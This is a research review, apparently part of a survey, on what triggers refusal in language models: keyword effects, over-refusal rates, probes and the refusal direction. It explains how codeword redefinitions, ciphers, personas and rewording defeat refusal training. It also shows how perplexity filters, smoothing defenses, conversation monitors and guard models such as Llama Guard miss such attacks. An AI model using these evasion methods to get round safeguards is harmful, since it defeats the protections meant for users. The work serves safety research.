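For every keyword, the model with stock refusals for that keyword answered the fewest questions. The total drop for "money" overstates the keyword's effect, because the score fell from 60% to 42% even when the stock refusals went with another keyword. Only the further drop of 6 points is specific to "money". Across the five keywords, the average drop from the middle column was about 11 points.

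There were only 50 questions per keyword, so a 6-point difference is three questions. But chance would be unlikely to produce the lowest score in the expected place all five times. The researchers changed only which replies contained a stock refusal, so the result is good evidence that training can link a word to refusal and that the link carries over to the word's harmless uses.

The regularity of the stock refusal may matter more than its wording. When Kim and Kim instead put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the model answered 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, not many more than with the refusals. They suggest that a fixed opening encourages a model to rely on superficial cues in the request. Leading developers train on far more varied data, so their models may rely less on such cues.

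### Over-refusal in current models

Current models hardly ever refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest that contain alarming words, which suggests that refusal does not depend heavily on words. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent harmless prompts from several collections to six commercial models in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused.

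| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar prompts. OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject are newer and harder, and all six models still refused a substantial share of at least one of them. However, these refusals aren't necessarily reactions to single words, because a prompt may be hard to classify when its purpose is unclear, and a more careful reader might hesitate too.

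The figures include only refusals the model wrote. Anthropic's filter, a separate classifier, blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. A user whose harmless question is blocked may therefore wrongly blame the model's training.

### Adding or replacing one word

It is better to measure a word's effect by changing only that word in the prompt. *Which Words a Model Fears* used this method on eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. Its first experiment added an alarming word unrelated to the request. If bicycles were a forbidden subject, this would be like writing "bicycle" at the end of a question about baking bread.

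The main comparison used 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered. Adding one unrelated alarming word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. To check whether Qwen3.5-4B, one of the eight, could identify the word as out of place, the researchers asked it in a separate conversation to name the word that had been inserted by accident. Even for prompts where it nearly always named the right word, adding the word raised the refusal rate by 19 to 33 points.

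This effect may partly depend on meaning, not just on words. In another test, the researchers added strongly alarming words to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In nearly 99% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. If someone asks how long to bake bread and then writes "bicycle", a model may reasonably treat the question as possibly being about bicycles too. The model could recognize the stray word when asked about it, but it didn't ignore the word when answering.

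Replacing a word with a synonym avoids most of this problem. The researchers took harmless OR-Bench prompts that the models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points, so editing the prompt doesn't by itself explain the drop. Only language models checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning, and even close synonyms can differ in tone. But the result is hard to explain unless refusal depends partly on word choice.

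The same kind of replacement reduced refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points. The models still refused most of them, although the edit had removed the word most responsible for the refusal. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the researchers could find no synonym that kept the meaning without harmful associations of its own. The word may matter most in those prompts, so the figures could understate its importance. A codeword avoids this limitation because a prompt can give the necessary meaning to an ordinary word.

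### What probes learn

Some researchers have looked for the answer in the model's internal representations. If a probe can read harmfulness from them, the model presumably represents harm as more than a list of words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) dispute this inference in *False Sense of Security*.

Probes trained on the representations of seven open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. But a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the same task, so a high score on such a test doesn't require any grasp of meaning.

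The probes detected only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from other collections, depending on the model and the training data. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest as harmful, which suggests that they had learned to react to alarming words.

The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests as well as their vocabulary. Wang and colleagues took harmful requests and replaced the harmful content with something harmless, keeping the grammar the same. A question about making a weapon, for instance, became a question about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the resulting prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

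Not every probe reacts so readily to alarming words. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on AdvBench and ordinary instructions, and it flagged only 12% of the safe XSTest prompts. But it also gave the unsafe ones an average harmfulness score of only 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.97 for AdvBench requests. Part of its success on safe prompts may have come from giving low scores to anything unlike AdvBench. Training the probe on more varied harmful requests made it more sensitive, but it then flagged 64% of the safe prompts.

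These results are a serious problem for using probes as a defense, but they are weak evidence about what triggers refusal. A probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of prompts it is trained on. The model's refusals may depend on different information, and the model may even represent harmfulness separately from refusal. So a probe that has learned the word "bicycle" doesn't prove that the model's refusals depend on that word.

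### Harmful requests without alarming words

Kwon also tested refusal itself, using public prompts that he sorted into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming. The harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, and he divided them using a list of trigger words he had fixed in advance. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, refused the prompts in each group.

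| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | 59% | 8% |

The model refused every harmful prompt, whether or not it contained a trigger word. If refusal had required one of those words, the refusal rate for harmful prompts without them would have been close to the 8% for similarly worded harmless prompts. The difference between the two harmless groups shows that alarming language can still cause refusals. But the alarming harmless prompts came from XSTest and the ordinary ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so they differed in more than vocabulary.

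A refusal rate of 100% also leaves no room for words to add anything. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model that refuses less readily. It refused 66% of harmful prompts with trigger words, 59% of those without, and 12% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. He summarized the results with a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{harm}} h + \beta_{\text{words}} w$$

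Here $p$ is the probability of refusal, $h$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is 1 for a prompt with alarming words and 0 otherwise. For SmolLM2, $\beta_{\text{harm}}$ was 2.83 and $\beta_{\text{words}}$ was 0.55, so harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17, while alarming words multiplied them by about 1.7.

The second figure is quite uncertain. With 120 prompts in each group, the gap between 66% and 59% could be due to chance, but the real effect could also be more than twice as large. The test is therefore much better at showing that meaning matters than at measuring how much words add.

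It also has two limitations that matter more for redefinition. First, both models have fewer than 2 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of the safe XSTest prompts, while none of the commercial models that Jordan tested refused more than 2.8%. Small models may base refusals more on alarming language than leading models do, and may also be worse at recognizing harm in unfamiliar wording.

The second is that the harmful prompts without trigger words still stated their meaning plainly. Some named a crime, such as insider trading, that wasn't on the list of trigger words. In the bicycle example, this is like removing every prompt containing "bicycle" or "bike" but keeping a question about how to fix a flat tire on a ten-speed. The question still contains familiar words that point to bicycles, and a model could have learned to refuse prompts containing those words too. No list of trigger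 words can include every phrase that training has linked to refusal.

Golchin and Wetter had harmful requests reworded to remove overtly alarming language. On AdvBench, this raised the average rate of harmful answers from ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, from about 4% to 88%. They conclude that refusals depend largely on such language. But the rewording often also changed the setting of the request, which could make a model less likely to refuse for other reasons. The result shows that changing how a request is presented can defeat refusal training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the alarming language.

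### Predictions for a redefined word

The dispute mixes up two claims. The first is that a model is more likely to refuse a request that contains alarming words than one that means the same thing without them. The second is that a model won't refuse a harmful request unless it contains alarming words. The experiments with synonyms and keywords support the first claim. Kwon's results count against the second, at least for harmful requests in plain English.

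The two claims have different consequences for a prompt in which "piano" stands for a forbidden bicycle.

| Situation | If words only add to refusal | If refusal needs words |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the codeword | It rarely refuses | It rarely refuses |
| The model understands the codeword | It refuses less often than it would a plain request, but more often than a harmless one | It still rarely refuses |
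| More context makes the meaning clearer | It refuses more often | It refuses more often only if the context contains alarming words |

The codeword studies fit the first claim better, though not perfectly. In Yona and colleagues' Gemma 3 tests, the larger models refused more often as the context grew. If refusal depended only on the missing word, the added context should not have increased refusals unless it contained other telltale words.

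A model can understand a codeword and still not refuse, since Doublespeak could not have scored as highly as it did on Llama-3.3-70B if the model had seldom understood the hidden request. The codeword raised that score by 47 percentage points, whereas synonyms reduced refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points. The models and measures differ, but the comparison suggests that a codeword does more than remove an alarming word.

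One explanation is that refusal responds to meaning only when the prompt expresses it in fairly familiar ways. A model could learn to refuse questions about bicycles, bikes and ten-speeds without learning to refuse a question about a "piano", even when it understands that the prompt has redefined the word to mean a bicycle. Such a model would pass Kwon's test and still be vulnerable to redefinition. This would be mismatched generalization on a small scale, because safety training would cover many ordinary descriptions of a subject but not the new meanings that a prompt gives to words.

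If the forbidden word itself makes refusal more likely, then, all else being equal, a model should refuse more often after a definition that contains the word than after sentences that convey the same meaning through usage without it. A definition can also cause over-refusal. If a prompt says that "bicycle" means "piano" and asks how to tune a bicycle, the request is harmless, but a model that reacts to the word may decline it.

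An experiment could separate the effects of words and meaning by using the same words in two prompts. The first would say that "piano" means "bicycle" and "flute" means "cello", and the second would swap the two meanings. Both would then ask how to repair a piano, which would mean a bicycle in the first prompt and a cello in the second. If a model understood both prompts but refused the first more often, the difference would have to come from the meaning assigned to "piano", because the vocabulary is the same.

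## Where in the network the new meaning arrives

A model that refuses based on what words mean in the prompt could still miss a codeword if the new meaning forms too late in the network. A codeword such as "piano" enters the network with its ordinary vector, and the layers gradually add what the prompt says about it. If refusal depends on an early layer, the vector there may still represent a musical instrument. Yona and colleagues suggested this explanation after tracing codewords through the layers of Llama models.

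### Turning a vector back into words

Researchers need a way to translate a model's internal representations into words. One method, the logit lens, reuses a step the model already performs. After the last layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. The logit lens applies this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer:

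$$p^{(i,l)} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,h^{(i,l)}\bigr)$$

Here $h^{(i,l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a toy model's vocabulary has only two words, and each vector is a pair of numbers used directly as the scores for "piano" and "bicycle". A vector of (2, 1) gives "piano" a probability of 73%. If a later layer changes it to (1, 3), "bicycle" has a probability of 88%.

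The method is quick but crude, because training never required the intermediate vectors to make sense when multiplied by $W_U$. Yona and colleagues tried it on one Doublespeak prompt in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. At the codeword, it gave the hidden word from about layer 55 onward. It failed on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where its top result for the codeword was "-shaped" from layer 18 to layer 29.

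The matrix also predicts the next token, not the current one. In the 70B model, the hidden word appeared by layer 40 at the word "a", just before the codeword. This was probably the model's prediction of what would follow "a", though Yona and colleagues took it as a sign that the new meaning had slightly affected the neighboring word.

The second method, Patchscopes, uses the model to translate a vector into words. Researchers run the prompt and save the codeword's vector at some layer. They then give the model a second prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "cat->cat; hello->hello; ?->", and replace the question mark's starting vector with the saved one. If the model continues with "bicycle", the saved vector probably carried that meaning. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced the method, describes it as a general framework that includes the logit lens as a special case.

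Patchscopes has its own biases. Vectors from early layers tend to produce the current word, and vectors from late layers increasingly produce the next one. The second prompt also makes some words more likely regardless of the vector it receives, and the best interpretation may be among the top ten continuations rather than first. Yona and colleagues therefore measured the probabilities of the codeword and the hidden word, and compared each with its probability when no vector was replaced.

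### Inside a successful attack

A Patchscopes analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 29 harmful requests, each with ten sentences of context. On average, Patchscopes decoded the codeword as its ordinary meaning in the early layers of the 32-layer model and as the hidden word in the middle to late layers. Layer 12, which earlier research linked most closely to refusal, was still among the layers where the ordinary meaning appeared.

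The early part of this result is not very surprising, because every token starts with a vector that depends only on the token itself, and Patchscopes tends to return the current word in early layers. The later change is more informative, since a request about a piano would rarely continue with "bicycle" immediately after "piano".

The average would also change gradually if the meaning switched abruptly within each request but at different layers, such as layer 15 in some requests and layer 25 in others.

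A larger problem is that the model had refused none of the 29 requests. The early-layer account predicts that the new meaning arrives earlier, or more strongly, when the model does refuse. There were no refused requests to compare, so the timing could be the same in both cases and have nothing to do with why the attack works.

### What the refusal direction is

The significance of layer 12 comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that it is the model's turn. The researchers recorded the vectors at these template tokens for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other:

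$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\mu_i^{(l)}$ is the average vector for harmful instructions at template token $i$ and layer $l$, and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ the average for harmless ones. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of token and layer. For each model, they kept the candidate that best prevented refusal when removed and caused it when added, while changing little else.

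A single direction was enough to control refusal in all 13 models. When the researchers added it, models declined even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses "can put strain on the body".

Arditi and colleagues called it a refusal direction because of its effect, but said that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

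*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed by category. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability or information. Steering along any of the directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

### Two explanations for the missed refusal

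Yona and colleagues offer two explanations for why the model answers. One is that refusal depends mostly on early layers, while the codeword's new meaning develops only in later layers. They compare this to a software bug in which someone changes a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

This is possible because information moves through a language model in only one direction. The attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, can be written as

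$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}\bigl(x_1^{(l)}, \ldots, x_i^{(l)}\bigr)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The formula means that layer 12 can use only what earlier tokens held at layer 12. If "piano" starts to mean "bicycle" at layer 20, no token can use that fact at layer 12, not even one the model writes later. Early layers get another chance only through the words of the reply, which enter the network from the bottom. A mention of pedals might then trigger a refusal, but by that time the model has started answering.

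The second explanation is the mixture of old and new meanings, which might also explain why more context made the larger Gemma 3 models refuse. The model would in effect have two thresholds for the strength of the new meaning, one for answering and a higher one for refusing. As an invented example, suppose this strength ranges from 0 to 1, and the model answers about bicycles above 0.4 and refuses above 0.7. A strength of 0.3 then produces advice about pianos, 0.5 a successful attack, and 0.8 a refusal.

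The first explanation could also account for the Gemma refusals if extra context made the new meaning arrive at an earlier layer. The two explanations are compatible, since a meaning that develops gradually would still be weak at layer 12.

### Is layer 12 where the model decides?

Arditi and colleagues chose their layers by how well steering worked there, which doesn't show which layers determine whether the model refuses. A change at layer 12 passes through all the later layers, so it can affect processing there that determines refusal. Layer 12 of 32 also isn't especially early. According to *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the refusal direction typically appears in the middle layers and rarely in the early ones.

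*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 of one multilingual model made refusal words about five times as likely when measured at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and had disappeared by the output. When the researchers added the direction again for every token of the reply, much of the refusal returned. Steering of this kind worked best at layers 11 and 12, although the model produced the refusal in later layers and over many tokens.

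Alarming words also have a late effect. *Which Words a Model Fears* compared the vectors of prompts ending in an alarming word with those of prompts ending in a neutral one. At the word itself, the difference mostly reflected the particular word and hardly predicted refusal. At the last two template tokens before the reply, different alarming words changed the vector in similar ways, and the size of that change predicted refusal much better.

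In Qwen3.5-4B, which also has 32 layers, nearly all of this shift came from layer 18 onward. Feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token's vector separately, contributed 73% of it, while standard attention directly to the alarming word contributed only 1%. The model's vectors already distinguished alarming words from neutral ones with over 90% accuracy in earlier layers, before most of the push toward refusal appeared.

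The researchers also changed the vectors at those two tokens in a late layer, nearly 90% of the way through each of eight models. Adding the shift raised refusal by 4 to 39 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. Refusal could therefore still be changed long after the equivalent of layer 12.

This makes the simplest version of the early-check explanation unlikely. If Llama-3-8B works like Qwen3.5-4B, a meaning that arrives in the middle layers could still affect refusal. But late layers may depend on information that the template tokens collected earlier, in which case a codeword's new meaning could still arrive too late. *Which Words a Model Fears* traced the mechanism in only one model and did not test redefined words, so it doesn't show which of these happens.

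### Recognizing harm without refusing

Both explanations concern whether the new meaning reaches the model's refusal mechanism. A model might also detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the models they studied represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to the researchers' post of the same name, the vectors at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused. Harmful requests that the model accepted grouped with other harmful requests at the first position and with harmless accepted requests at the second.

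To test whether the directions had different effects, the researchers added a question to harmless instructions about whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally did not change it.

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, because simply pushing the model toward refusal would not make it say "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because, as a reader of the post pointed out, "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. Steering toward refusal might make the model say "No" regardless of its judgment of the request, so the answer doesn't prove that the judgment is unchanged.

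Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared 26 types of jailbreak by measuring how closely the model's vectors matched a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. Effective jailbreaks lowered this measure of recognition in most of the models, but the size of the drop did not track success. Asking for a poem caused one of the largest drops without being among the most successful attacks, while one persona attack succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen1.5-14B with a smaller drop.

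The researchers then tested how much the drop mattered. They computed the average change each type of jailbreak caused in the model's vectors, and subtracted it while the model processed successful jailbreaks of other types. They repeated the test after removing the part of the change that lay along the harmfulness direction. The table shows how many attacks still worked.

| Subtracted from the model's vectors | Vicuna 13B | MPT 7B |
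|---|---|---|
| A random change of the same size | 66% | 71% |
| The change caused by another jailbreak | 2% | 5% |
| The same, without the harmfulness part | 48% | 7% |

On Vicuna, removing the harmfulness part made the subtraction only somewhat better than a random change, so most of its benefit had come from restoring the model's recognition of harm. On MPT, removing it hardly mattered, so the jailbreaks must have shared some other mechanism. Both models are old. Ball and colleagues also left out Base64 and ROT13, so the results may not apply to encoded requests.

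These studies probably disagree partly because they used different attacks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B before and during the reply, for three kinds of successful jailbreak.

| Attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model plays a persona without rules | High | Low | High |
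| Another model keeps rewording the request | Low | High | High |
| Program code hides the request | Low | Low | Moderate |

In the persona attack, the model recognized the harm but didn't refuse. The code attack, which is the closest of the three to a cipher, looked almost harmless until the model began its reply, and the signals probably came too late to change the model's response. In the rewording attack, the refusal signal was high before the reply but the model answered anyway, so a high reading along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

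Chua and colleagues built their directions from AdvBench requests and everyday conversations. Measurements based on such different collections may partly reflect style rather than harm, as *False Sense of Security* showed for probes. The rewording attack changes a request's style, which might partly explain its low harmfulness reading.

### A direct test with a cipher

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, came closest to testing the early-check explanation on redefined symbols. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and Frank looked for heads that help turn the detection of a sensitive subject into refusal. In each of three small open models, he found a middle-layer head, which he called a gate, that seemed to start this process, and several later heads that strengthened it.

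The gate was only a small part of the mechanism. Human raters judged all 33 sampled replies from Phi-4-mini to be refusals, and 32 of 33 after Frank disabled its gate. Disabling ten heads spread across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. This is further evidence that refusal does not depend on a single check at a single layer.

He then taught the models a letter substitution through examples in the prompt. The signal that normally shows a sensitive subject fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma-2-2B. At the gate's layer, encoded requests looked like harmless ones. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above the harmless level at layers 24 to 29, well after the gate at layer 13.

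The early-check explanation predicts this, and an intervention gave it some support. When Frank replaced the gate's output in Phi-4-mini with the gate's output for the same request in plain text, an automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 replies, compared with none before. The same kind of test produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but that model had refused only 9 of the 120 plain requests, so there were few refusals to restore.

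However, the models may not have understood the cipher. They mostly responded to encoded requests by trying to decode the text or treating it as a puzzle. The late signal could reflect processing of the cipher rather than a recovered meaning, in which case the test can't show that the meaning arrived too late. Frank leaves both possibilities open. Doublespeak provides better evidence of understanding, because a model can't give a harmful answer to the hidden request without understanding it.

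### A measurement that would separate the explanations

Researchers could combine these methods with the earlier idea of paired prompts. The two prompts in a pair use the same words and end in the same question about a piano, but "piano" means a forbidden bicycle in one and a harmless cello in the other. Researchers would keep only the pairs in which the model clearly understood both meanings, then measure harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template.

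| Harmfulness in the bicycle prompt, compared with the cello prompt | Refusal signal, compared in the same way | Likely explanation if the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| No higher | No higher | It did not recognize the request as harmful |
| Higher | No higher | It recognized the harm, but this did not lead to refusal |
| Higher | Higher | The refusal signal was too weak, or something else overrode it |

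Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most alike around layer 12 and much more distinct in the late layers. A measurement at layer 12, where Doublespeak's codewords still had their ordinary meaning, could therefore hardly distinguish the first row of the table from the second.

It also matters that both prompts end with the same question. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) trained many similar models and found that, in 71 of 75 training runs, the harmfulness reading depended mostly on which token ended the instruction. If one prompt ended in "piano" and the other in "bicycle", the comparison might measure little more than the difference between those words.

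These readings would show what the model represents, but not whether it uses that information. To test the early-check explanation, researchers could copy the vector for "bicycle" from a plain request into the codeword's position at different layers. If refusal returned only when they copied it in at or before layer 12, the meaning had been arriving too late for the check. If copying it in at layer 20 worked just as well, the late arrival would not explain the attack.

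They could also add the harmfulness direction and see whether the model refused, with harmless prompts as a control. When Kwon tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B against an attack that supplies the beginning of the reply, the best settings restored refusal of 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless ones. The same representation had separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly when it was used only for detection.

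Testing the mixed-meaning explanation requires comparing codeword requests that the model refused with ones it answered. If the explanation is right, the hidden meaning should be stronger in the refused requests at the same layer, even after researchers account for any telltale words in the context. The original Patchscopes test doesn't allow this comparison because the model answered all 29 requests.

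## Filters that read only the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words, and people were getting around such lists on social platforms before chatbots were common. TikTok users write "unalive" instead of "kill", and Firoozfar and colleagues list "spicy content" as a euphemism for pornography. Moderators can add "unalive" to the list once they notice it, because it has hardly any other use, but adding "spicy" would also block recipes.

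*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes using codewords to evade detection as a trade-off, since a codeword that hides its meaning from a detector may also hide it from readers. An attacker who redefines a word in a prompt mostly avoids this problem, because only the model needs to understand the codeword and the prompt can explain it. A blocklist containing "bicycle" would catch a prompt that defines "piano" as "bicycle", along with every harmless question about bicycles. It would miss a prompt that never mentions "bicycle" and conveys the meaning through the way it uses "piano".

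Other filters don't need a list, but each makes some assumption about what an attack looks like.

### Filters that look for unusual text

A perplexity filter assumes that attacks look odd. It uses a small language model to measure how surprising a prompt is:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ given the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Researchers developed these filters to catch attacks that add a string of machine-generated near-gibberish to a request. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites earlier work in which nearly 90% of such strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

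A codeword prompt is much less odd than that. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and five of them are as surprising as "piano" in a sentence about flat tires, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the other 95 each have a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is about 27, compared with 20 without the five surprising tokens. A joke or a poem could easily have a higher perplexity.

A filter can detect ciphered text without decoding it, because tokenizers have single tokens for common words but must build scrambled words out of short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) used this in *Broken-Token* to flag encoded prompts by their average number of characters per token. In one of their examples, a 613-character passage took 128 GPT-4o tokens in English and 294 after its letters were shifted along the alphabet. The average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1, below their threshold of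 2.92.

Researchers tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With the GPT-4o tokenizer, it distinguished encoded prompts from ordinary ones with at least 99.4% accuracy for every encoding. It also found encoded passages inside ordinary text by checking a few tokens at a time. Chinese and Arabic prompts looked like encoded ones until the researchers added a second tokenizer to recognize them.

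This method detects encoding, which is often harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs risky prompts with harmless ones in the same format, such as a request to decode a Base64 message that says "Hello World". One of its harmless examples asks the model to replace every "old_name" in a document with "new_name", which is a kind of redefinition. An attacker could also use a code that swaps whole words for other common words. The result would make little sense, so its perplexity would be high, but its number of characters per token would be normal.

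Perplexity thresholds also transfer badly from one set of prompts to another. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold intended to flag at most 1% of safe prompts. It flagged 26.75% of the paper's 2,000 safe prompts and 28.67% of its jailbreak prompts, which covered ten kinds of jailbreak.

### Defenses that try to break the attack

Smoothing assumes that attacks are fragile. SmoothLLM, the best-known version, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's replies. If the changes break the attack in each copy with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the defense works with $N$ copies is

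$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the defense works more than 99% of the time when $\alpha = 0.8$, but only about 0.2% of the time when $\alpha = 0.1$. Voting therefore helps only if the changes usually break the attack.

A few typos are unlikely to stop a redefinition from working. A model that has learned that "piano" means "bicycle" can probably still read "pjano". A letter substitution should also tolerate a few typos, because each wrong letter in the code becomes one wrong letter in the message. "Chain" might come out as "chxin", which most readers could correct.

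Semantic smoothing instead rewords each copy of the prompt to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. But a faithful paraphrase of a codeword prompt keeps the codeword and its meaning. If the prompt is in cipher, the rewording model has to decode the text, leave it unchanged or garble it. Garbling it would stop the attack but would also ruin a harmless encoded message.

Erase-and-Check is designed for attacks that append text to a plainly harmful request. It deletes more and more text from the end and runs a safety filter on what remains after each deletion. Deleting text from a codeword prompt never reveals a plain question about bicycles. Removing the question leaves only the sentences that set up the codeword, which may look harmless.

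### An audit of six defenses

Pratap and colleagues tested whether these assumptions hold for fluent attacks. Before looking at the results, they wrote down how each of six defenses should fail if its assumption was wrong. They then tried 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 13,800 records, including repeated settings and a separate test of longer conversations. The attacks used role-play, hypothetical scenarios, rewording and requests split over several turns. They didn't include codewords or ciphers, so the study is relevant to redefinition only because a codeword prompt is also fluent and carries its intent in its meaning.

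The table gives attack success rates for single prompts. Without a defense, only Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 answered any of them.

| Defense | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Erase-and-Check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

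Self-denoised smoothing hides some of the words and has the model fill them in. It did best on average, but only because of its large effect on Granite. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. Deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt did not change the success rate under Erase-and-Check, as expected if the harmful intent is spread throughout the text.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that a defense can make a model less safe. Their main example is Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. They may be right, but another result casts doubt on this. Erase-and-Check is supposed only to block prompts, so it shouldn't make a model more compliant, yet DeepSeek-R1 answered none of the attacks without a defense and 11% with Erase-and-Check. Random variation or some detail of the setup must explain that increase, and could also explain much of the 14-point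 rise on Phi-4. It is safer to conclude that none of the defenses helped consistently.

The sixth defense was a monitor that read the conversation after each of four turns. Attackers succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations with a successful attack, and in 15.1% of those without one. A conversation that raised an alarm was therefore slightly less likely than average to contain a successful attack.

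### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. If it reads only the prompt, it must recognize the harm there to catch an attack.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two open guards, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, with 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They encoded the prompts in 19 ways and told the guard the name of the encoding each time. The table shows how many prompts out of 100 each guard blocked.

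| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain | 23 | 45 |
| Harmful, plain | 98 | 99 |
| Harmful, with invisible characters between the letters | 83 | 71 |
| Harmful, with the words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Harmful, in each of 12 ciphers and standard encodings | 0 to 2 | 0 |

The ciphers and encodings included Base64, Morse code and shifted alphabets. The guards blocked almost none of these prompts, so they evidently didn't treat unfamiliar text as a warning sign. It is less clear whether they decoded any of it. The model on which Meta built Llama Guard couldn't decode one of the shifted alphabets at all. The researchers' first analysis, which used a probe, had suggested that Llama Guard detected the harm in 77% of prompts under that alphabet without blocking them, but further checks didn't support this result.

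The remedy depends on whether the guard understood the prompt. More training on verdicts could help a guard that understood the prompt and still called it safe, but a guard that can't read the prompt needs to learn the code or have something else decode it. With the invisible characters, there was evidence that Llama Guard passed about 8 of the 100 harmful prompts despite recognizing the harm, and that WildGuard passed about 7 in the same way. For the ciphers, Zhang and colleagues left open which of the two problems the guards had.

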